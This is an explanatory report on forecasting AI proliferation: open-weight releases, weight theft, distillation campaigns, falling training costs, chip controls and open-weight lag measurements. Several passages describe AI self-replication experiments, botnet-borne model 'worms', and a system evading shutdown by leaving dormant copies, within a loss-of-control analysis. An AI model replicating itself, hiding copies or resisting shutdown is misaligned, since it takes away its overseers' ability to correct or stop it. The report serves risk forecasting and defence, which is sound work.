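# Forecasting AI proliferation and judging whether a spreading system can be shut down

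## What AI proliferation is and what a forecast of it has to say

AI proliferation is the spread of AI models, or of their capabilities, beyond the people who first controlled them. People cause most of this spread, as when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, a rival imitates a model it cannot download, or a thief copies one. A system might also spread by self-replication, setting up working copies of itself on one machine after another without human help. As of December 2026, spread by people is routine. Self-replication has happened in laboratories under simplified conditions, and experts disagree about when it will happen elsewhere.

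### Models, weights and copies

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that record those strengths are called the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, using a vast number of examples, and the final weights are stored in a file. The file for GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, holds 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte. Small models have fewer than ten billion weights and fit on a laptop. Anyone who has the file can run the model. Running a model to produce outputs is called inference.

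Training a powerful AI model costs far more than running it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, measured the cost of using models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Its test was a long attempt at breaking into a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. At advertised rates, the attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, though both stalled partway. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had already pointed out the consequence, that far more people can afford to misuse a powerful model than can afford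 to make one.

What keeps those people away from a closed model is that its weights stay with the developer. Everyone else sends it requests through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. (News reports often call such models "open source", though most come without the data and code that went into training them.)

Some of a closed model's ability can spread without anyone copying its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and the new model picks up part of what the original can do. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. Distillation brings other models closer to the frontier, meaning the highest capability that any model has reached, but it does not by itself advance the frontier because it needs an existing model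 to learn from.

A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a model connected to software tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a store of notes, so that it can act over many steps. Self-replication requires an agent because the system has to find another machine, get into it, copy the files across and start the model there.

### Spread by people and self-replication

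When people spread a model, someone decides on each transfer, though not necessarily the developer. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, against the terms of access. Theft of a closed model's weights is rarer, or at least less visible. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

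In forecasting, self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help along the way. A person may still start the process, just as a criminal releases a computer worm, malicious software that then spreads between machines on its own.

What counts as a copy is debatable. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a study of what it called a weight-based replicator. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes this as malware that carries a model's weights and the software needed to run them. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, discusses a much smaller replicator, the kind of agent that people build with the open-source framework OpenClaw. Such an agent consists of a few text files and draws on a language model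 that may run elsewhere. It is easy to copy because only the text files need copying, but the copy stops working if nobody serves it a model.

The definition also excludes some of what made headlines. In Anthropic's main test, GLM-5.2 moved through a network of eight simulated devices, but as Tom's Hardware points out, it installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each one. GLM-5.2 itself stayed on a separate server because the devices could not have held it. The large model directed the spread of the small one, and neither copied itself.

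When people spread AI models, they make self-replication easier. A closed model would first have to get its own weights off its developer's servers, which *Personality self-replicators* rates as quite difficult for current frontier models. An open-weight model doesn't face that obstacle because its weights are already on public websites. Once someone publishes a model that can carry out the whole copying sequence and is small enough to run on the machines within reach, a person could start a self-replicating system, deliberately or through carelessness, without the weights having to be stolen or the model having to escape.

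A forecast of self-replication therefore depends on a forecast about open-weight models, and in particular about their lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. On hacking tasks, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and treats this interval as preparation time for defenders. Model size also matters, because a public, capable model can still be a terabyte too large for the devices it would have to run on.

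### Probability, date, extent and reversibility

A forecast of AI proliferation needs to include how probable the spread is, by what date, how far it will go, and whether anyone could reverse it. Without these details, a forecast that AI systems "will soon spread on their own" gives readers almost nothing to act on. Anthropic's October study is a good case to check for them because its forecast drew wide coverage and responses from several outside experts.

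The date is the clearest part of a forecast. According to Reuters in The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic expected small models to be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, with small weight-based replicators following soon after. Chris Canal, who runs the model-testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that summer 2027 was nearer the time to be really worried.

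The forecast, as Reuters reported it, applies only "if the trend holds" and doesn't say how likely that is. It also concerns an ability, and several more things must happen before that ability leads to an outbreak. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small enough open-weight model has a 90% chance of acquiring the ability by some date, that somebody then has a 50% chance of setting it loose, and that once loose it has a 20% chance of spreading faster than defenders remove it. The chance of a lasting outbreak is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9%. One person could quote 90% and another 9% without disagreeing, because the figures refer to different events. Much of the apparent dispute over self-replication may be of this sort, and forecasters can avoid it by stating which event their probability refers to.

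Extent means how many actors or copies there are, and at what capability. For spread by people, it is natural to count the actors who could now run a model of a given capability. For self-replication, it is natural to count copies, but the number of infected devices can greatly overstate that count. Anthropic's researchers based their estimate of reach on Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that infected more than two million machines at its peak, most of them cheap Android TV boxes. In an AFP report published by ETV Bharat as *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), they called the estimate rough because it rests on one type of gadget and one past botnet. The researchers linked 15 such boxes to run one mid-sized model, which produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that ratio, a botnet of Kimwolf's size would hold some 130,000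 copies, all extremely slow. They could still do harm, but the danger is different from that of a few hundred copies of a frontier model on fast hardware.

Michael Bailey, who studies botnets at Georgia Tech, told Engadget that self-replicating models are real and on the way, but called it "a completely open question" whether they would take the form, or have the consequences, that Anthropic describes. A survey limited to whether such systems are coming would miss that doubt and show Bailey and Anthropic in agreement.

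Whether proliferation can be reversed is the question forecasts most often leave out. Anthropic's researchers did address it, advising both hardening systems against replicators and preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay" (quoted in CBS News, *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*). How far they are right depends on who can stop the model.

### Who would have to act to stop a model

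When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can watch how people use it, ban particular users, repair a safeguard, or withdraw the model altogether. Only one company has to act, and it can do so in an afternoon. Most people who say that someone could always shut an AI system down have this situation in mind, and they are largely right about a closed model whose weights have not leaked.

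A developer who regrets publishing a model's weights achieves little by deleting the original file. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who has already downloaded the model keeps it. Every one of those people, in every country, would have to delete their copy voluntarily, and nobody has a list of them. A model can also be remade after it is withdrawn. In 2023, Stanford researchers used distillation to make Alpaca, an imitation of ChatGPT, for less than $600. They took it offline over concerns about cost and safety, but Anderljung and colleagues note that the code and instructions for making it again stayed on GitHub. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest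 because the risks cross borders and no one can recall the weights.

Clearing copies of a self-replicating system from thousands of hijacked devices would take even more people. No company runs the system, so no one could shut it down centrally. Manufacturers would have to issue fixes, which they often do not do for the cheapest gadgets. Internet providers would have to cut off infected machines, and owners, most of whom would not know that anything was wrong, would have to clean or replace their devices. The security expert Bruce Schneier said in Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* that you patch a home router by throwing it away and buying a new one. All this would have to happen faster than the system makes new copies. Anthropic expects infections to double over days rather than minutes, which gives defenders some hope.

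Even a successful shutdown might not last. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a system working against its pursuers could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when they relax. If the system ran on an open-weight model, the original file would still be on the internet after every infected device had been dealt with, so defenders who ended one outbreak might be unable to prevent another.

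### Loss of control

The extreme case of irreversibility is a loss of control scenario, which Bengio and colleagues define as one in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Their glossary defines it more loosely, with "no clear path" to regaining control. A forecasting question should use only one of these definitions, because a slow and extremely expensive clean-up with a known method would meet the first but arguably not the second.

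Gruetzemacher adopts the stricter wording, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, and treats the two cases separately. If it is extremely costly, governments need a plan to contain the system, remove it and recover afterwards. If it is impossible, no response plan helps, and the only useful work is to prevent that situation.

Most proliferation does not meet this definition. A published model is beyond its developer's control, but each copy has an owner who can switch it off. Criminals who use AI to steer a botnet still control it. Even a self-replicating system that nobody controls would meet the definition only if getting rid of it were extremely costly, and removing it from a few thousand infected TV boxes probably would not be.

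Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. Some of those capabilities have since grown quickly. In a May 2026 study, the success rate of Anthropic's models at a laboratory self-replication task had risen from 6% to 81% within a year, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Yet an October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, still finds such scenarios only weakly plausible, though it supports continued monitoring of the abilities that could lead to them. These findings are compatible because replication is only one of seven relevant capabilities that Bengio and colleagues list, alongside others such as deception and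 the evasion of oversight. They add that a system would also need a tendency to use its capabilities against human control and an opportunity to do so. The probability of loss of control therefore has to be estimated separately, even when self-replication by some date is highly probable.

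## How a capability passes from its developer to others

A capability can pass from its developer to others by four routes. The developer can publish the model's weights, somebody can steal or leak them, or a rival can distil the model. Even if none of this happens, others can build an equally capable model once training becomes cheap enough. The quickest route takes hours and the slowest takes years, so a forecast of when a capability will be widespread depends heavily on which routes are open.

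### Publication of weights

Running a published model requires only enough storage for the file and enough chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the resulting spread as immediate and irreversible.

The main delay in a capability's spread is the time a developer willing to publish its model takes to catch up with the closed models, currently months rather than years. After that, only the developer's release schedule and the model's size slow the spread. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the full weights for 27 July, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2, and within days of the launch Moonshot was so short of computing power that it stopped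 registering new users. Few individuals could run such a model at home, but they could rent the hardware or use a copy hosted by a company. Size therefore limits how many copies can run at once more than it limits who can use one.

### Theft and leaks

A thief needs an insider or a way into the developer's systems, and enough time to move a very large file out unnoticed. The preparation may take months, but a successful thief gets the whole model. Theft can therefore give others a frontier capability with no lag, whereas the other routes usually deliver something older or weaker.

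Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, governments and major terrorist groups to try to steal the model's weights. How far the model then spreads depends on who has it. A government would probably keep stolen weights to itself, so only one more actor would have the model. A leaker who posts the weights online, as users did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, makes the model available to anyone.

Forecasters have no base rate for the theft of frontier models, because no confirmed case was public as of December 2025 and a spy agency that stole one would be unlikely to announce it. They can still calculate the risk under an assumed rate. If five companies hold frontier models and each has an independent 5% chance per year of having one stolen, the chance of at least one theft within three years is 1 − 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or 54%. If the yearly chance is 1%, it falls to 14%. Public evidence doesn't show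 which yearly rate is closer to the truth.

Anthropic's actions offer some indirect evidence of how developers see the risk of weight theft. Its share prospectus of October 2026 disclosed that it had delayed training a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against such theft, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the delay lasted at least six weeks, from November to January, and cited alignment work as well as security. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check the original date, but it accepts that the schedule changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. If the schedule did change, Anthropic presumably thought its existing protection wasn't good enough for the next model.

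### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer needs access to the stronger model's outputs, a model of its own to train and the chips to train it. The developer can start collecting outputs almost as soon as the stronger model is released, though training and testing its own model take longer. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic described how the Chinese developer MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

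Distillation passes on only some of a model's capabilities. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, and found the method in mainstream industrial use. According to Reuters, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips, but it can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper system. What does transfer may still be worrying, and the original model's safeguards do not transfer with it. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic reported from its own research that distillation can help a model towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects.

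Distillation is often legitimate, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over large, covert campaigns. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report accused seven Chinese developers and gave volumes for five of them.

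| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The remaining two are SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to Claude and to OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the exchanges.

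The total of about 190 million is some twelve times the February figure, but the ratio doesn't measure growth, because the periods differ and Anthropic can only count what it detects. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. The September figure for an overlapping three months was five times as high. Alibaba may have sped up in July, or Anthropic may have traced more of the traffic to Alibaba. Probably both happened, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

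Attribution also rests largely on Anthropic's word. The company matched internet addresses, payment patterns and account details, and in February it said some of the Moonshot traffic matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't inspect those records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But the US government has backed it. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024, as reported in Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

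China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. It also called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The second reply is a defence of the practice and would hold even if the allegations were true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts.

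Moonshot's case is the most contested. In July the White House said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Moonshot attributed K3's performance to original changes in its architecture. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the claim and others to K3's technical innovations. But Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider. That is consistent with distillation, but a model could also learn to do this from Claude's answers on the web. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot drawing mainly on the Opus models, which are less capable than Fable.

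Stronger evidence came in November from people who were not making accusations. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because it had become harder to collect outputs from Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, also quotes a source who said safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5, Zhipu's next flagship.

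So defences slow this route, although *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) may still be right that the United States can't close it. Collectors move to whichever good model is least protected. Anthropic saw Zhipu's staff give up on Fable and switch to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards weaker. A forecaster should therefore look at the least protected model near the frontier, since one company's improved defences may only send collectors to another company's model.

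### Re-creation as training gets cheaper

Someone who cannot obtain or imitate a model can still train an equivalent. This takes suitable data, people who know how to do it and computing power, and the cost of the computing falls every year. According to Pilz and colleagues, training a program to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

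Their model has two steps. A developer invests *i* dollars in computing, which buys *b* = *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*) operations on the hardware of the day. The training methods of the day then turn those operations into performance, *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*b*), measured directly by something such as accuracy at predicting text. Together, the steps give *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)). Both functions improve over time, so the same investment buys more performance each year.

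This has two effects. Any fixed level of performance becomes cheaper, so more actors can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Any fixed budget also buys a higher level of performance, which they call the performance effect. If a dangerous ability appears once performance passes some threshold, a company with an enormous budget reaches it first, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the first company has moved well beyond it.

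The interval between the first and the last of these events can be used to prepare, for instance by repairing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leading developers' better models could help by finding security holes before weaker models can exploit them. Better models may help less in biology, because a cure can be harder to find than a toxin. The usable interval may also be shorter than it looks, since developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after releasing it. Some specialised models also take little compute to train. The protein-structure predictor AlphaFold took about 10<sup>20</sup> operations, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

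To turn the access effect into years, one needs a rate. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that the same capability takes about a sixth as many operations as it did a year earlier. Suppose that a capability costs $100 million to train today and that an actor has $1 million. The cost has to fall by a factor of 100, and after *t* years it has fallen by a factor of 6<sup>*t*</sup>. Setting 6<sup>*t*</sup> = 100 gives

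*t* = ln 100 / ln 6 = 4.61 / 1.79 ≈ 2.6 years.

An actor with $10 million waits 1.3 years, and every further tenfold drop in budget adds another 1.3.

Cheaper hardware shortens the wait. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubles about every two years, or grows about 1.4-fold each year. Multiplying this by six gives a yearly improvement of about 8.5-fold, which reduces the wait to 2.2 years. Distillation can also lower the starting cost, because the actor needs less trial and error to get good training material. If it cut the cost to a fifth (an invented figure), the wait would be 1.4 years.

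Published methods matter because the calculation assumes that the actor knows the best current techniques. An actor whose methods are a year out of date needs six times as many operations, which raises the cost of the capability today to $600 million and the wait to 3.0 years. Publishing the missing techniques would bring the wait back to 2.2 years.

| Case | Cost today | Yearly improvement | Wait with $1 million |
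|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms only | $100 million | 6 times | 2.6 years |
| Cheaper hardware as well | $100 million | 8.5 times | 2.2 years |
| Hardware and distillation | $20 million | 8.5 times | 1.4 years |
| Hardware, but methods a year old | $600 million | 8.5 times | 3.0 years |

These results depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved only threefold a year, the basic wait would be 4.2 years instead of 2.6. The calculation also leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, all of which lengthen the wait. The same arithmetic illustrates the performance effect. By the time the actor with $1 million gets the capability, a company that still spends $100 million can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start.

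The basic model assumes that everyone uses only models they have trained themselves. Without that assumption, the actor with $1 million will usually download what somebody richer has published, probably long before 2.6 years have passed. The falling-cost calculation is most useful when every developer able to reach a capability withholds it, because it then estimates how long the withholding can work.

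### Frontier models below 10<sup>26</sup> operations

Regulators and forecasters often use the number of operations in a training run to identify models that might be dangerous, and 10<sup>26</sup> is a common threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that speed, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million if chips rent for $2 an hour. If frontier capability required runs of this size, few organisations could afford them, and their purchases would be fairly easy to spot.

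On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, many of them with considerably fewer. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's computing needs. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations alone could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers.

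A forecast that counts only training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> will therefore miss some frontier models, and it will predict that others re-create them later than they actually do. It also misses improvements made after pretraining, the initial training on text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and this can add a great deal of ability. In Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4o and o1 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but o1 scored 142.5 on an index of overall capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model can attempt the same kind of improvement without paying for the pretraining.

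In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that some proposals for international agreements would let developers publish their algorithms because inspectors would be watching every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. backslashN warned that if frontier models need so little computing, unwatched clusters may soon be large enough, or may be already. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that the disclosure covers "most" Claude models and that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more computing.

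McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, and the methods behind that efficiency are mostly secret, so an outsider with the same number of chips would get a weaker model. For now, the disclosure means that secret methods hold back imitators more than had been thought, and chips less. But methods can spread quickly through publications, leaks or employees who change jobs. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, which would raise the sixfold rate and shorten every wait in the table above.

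### Chip controls and weight security

Since 2022 the United States has required licences for shipping H100 chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent them in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to The Business Times, it requires licences for computing arrangements above the equivalent of about 750 H100s in data centres outside the United States. Operators that were already providing such services have 90 days to get a licence, so the full effect can't appear before mid-February 2027. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies.

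Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents the computing power for its training and prefers overseas providers. One anonymous source with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that in the worst case, where it lost all overseas access, the company expected the usual gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, so the cut-off may be only partial. Safeguards against distillation were also slowing the company, so a late K4 wouldn't show which was responsible.

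A forecast can still include the expected delay. Suppose each Moonshot release matches what closed models could do six months before its release. With a release every six months, Moonshot's lag grows from six months to twelve between releases and averages nine. With one release a year, it grows from six months to eighteen and averages twelve. Doubling the interval therefore adds three months to the average lag, if closed models keep improving at a steady pace. The lag of the best open-weight model overall would grow less if other developers kept publishing, and more if the chip shortage also made each release weaker.

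Forecasters have to consider chip controls and distillation together. Reuters noted that distillation could undercut the controls, because developers can draw on American models for abilities that would otherwise take more computing to develop. Anthropic accepts that distillation undermines the controls but argues that it also strengthens the case for them, since distilling on a large scale requires advanced chips. Anthropic has long supported export controls, but the two claims are compatible because distillation reduces the number of chips a developer needs, though not to zero.

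In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for controls on both AI chips and model weights. They compare advanced AI chips to the fissile material in nuclear weapons because both are scarce physical inputs that governments can track, and they want states to know where the chips are and keep them from smugglers and terrorists. They also want developers and governments to protect model weights from spies and insiders, because a thief who gets the weights avoids the whole cost of developing the model.

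The access effect is a serious objection to the first half of this. The number of chips needed for a given AI capability shrinks considerably from year to year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. A cluster of 750 H100s, the new rule's threshold, running at 40% of its maximum speed would today need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the threshold is an obstacle to re-creating a model of that size. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and the cluster's owner adopts the improvements, an equivalent run started a year from now will take about 21 months, and one started a year later will take less than four. In that case, a fixed threshold would protect a given capability for around two years.

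A two-year delay may be well worth having if defenders use the time. Regulators can lower the licensing threshold as training gets cheaper, though they would then have to license far more ordinary customers. Chip controls would also limit the scale of misuse even after the capability had spread, because the number of copies of a model somebody can run depends on their chips. Cheaper training does not weaken the case for securing model weights, since stolen weights would give outsiders the current frontier model rather than one a year old.

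## How far freely downloadable models trail the frontier

Anyone who cannot train or steal a powerful model can wait until somebody publishes one that is as good. Estimates from 2026 mostly put this wait, called the lag, at four to ten months. The estimates differ mainly because researchers test different skills and use different rules for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up.

### How researchers measure a lag

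A researcher picks a level of capability *c*, usually a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The researcher then finds the date when a closed model first reached that score and the date when an open-weight model first did, and subtracts one from the other:

lag(*c*) = *t*<sub>open</sub>(*c*) − *t*<sub>closed</sub>(*c*)

OpenAI released the closed model o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and it set new highs on several benchmarks. The open-weight model DeepSeek R1 passed those scores 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025.

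The subtraction works only for levels that both kinds of model have reached. Suppose that closed models reach three successive levels in January, April and July, and that an open-weight model reaches the lowest of them in June. In August, the only completed lag is five months. The April level has gone unmatched for four months and the July level for one, and nobody knows how much longer either will last. Averaging only the completed lags can therefore underestimate the typical lag, because it leaves out those that haven't ended.

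Published lags measure how long ago the best closed model was no better than today's best open-weight one. Forecasters usually want to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model, which no one can measure until it happens. The published lag is a good substitute only if both kinds of model keep improving at about the same pace.

Careful researchers date each completed lag by the release of the open-weight model. If they dated it by the release of the closed model, the most recent lags would always look short, because the data would include only the recent capability levels that open-weight models had matched quickly.

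### Early examples

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues collected five cases of AI capabilities spreading and estimated how long each took.

| Original model | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, which generates faces | Nvidia published the model itself | Immediate |
| LLaMA, a language model | Users posted the weights online | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT | Stanford researchers imitated it with Alpaca | About 3 months |
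| GPT-3, a language model | DeepMind built the stronger Gopher | About 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures | Researchers published OpenFold, a similar model | About 2 years |

Not all of these times are lags in the sense used here. DeepMind kept Gopher closed, so that case shows how quickly a rival caught up, not how quickly the public did. Anderljung and colleagues warned that the cases were not necessarily typical. They also wrote that when developers offered a model only through a programming interface, others commonly reproduced or beat its results within one to two years.

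### Estimates for general capability

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it reported that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by three months on average, or about 7 points on the index. In its update of 29 May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months and 8 points.

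Epoch got the four-month figure by calculating a lag for each day in the period. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamplings of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the recalculations.

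This rule is generous, since an open-weight model can satisfy it while probably being worse. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). By the stricter rule, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release, and its lag kept growing afterwards.

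Even six months may be too short an estimate for some purposes. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch also gives two reasons why its figure may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Companies also sometimes hold back their most capable models, so the index doesn't include them.

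A comparison across 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, suggests how much the tuning matters. It measures the lag at a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart. Open-weight models lag by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The private figure could be somewhat too high. Some testers run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and these companies' copies may perform slightly worse than the developer's own. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private benchmarks. But both problems would have to be large to explain a lag nearly twice as long.

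The lag also depends on the skill. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier in December 2025, and similar at hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier in February 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's studies, reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

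### The UK institute's test on hacking

The most detailed estimates of the lag are for hacking, the skill that matters most for self-replication. In its July 2026 study, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were the most likely to be the best open-weight models at hacking. It gave them two kinds of test and looked for closed models that had performed about as well.

The narrow test had 70 tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, taking programs apart to see how they work, and breaking codes. AISI graded 18 as suitable for a technically minded beginner, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience in security, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

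GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The earlier range of 6 to 10 months came from AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The longer test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, each dependent on earlier ones. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking.

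AISI's range of 4 to 7 months therefore runs from GLM-5.2's result on the narrow tasks to its result on the network. It is not a confidence interval, and the study doesn't imply any particular probability that the next open-weight model will arrive within it.

The longer lag on the network may mean that open-weight models are weaker at long tasks than their scores on short ones suggest. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, took the lag as a sign that open-weight models sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. AISI treated the network result as weaker evidence because it had far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

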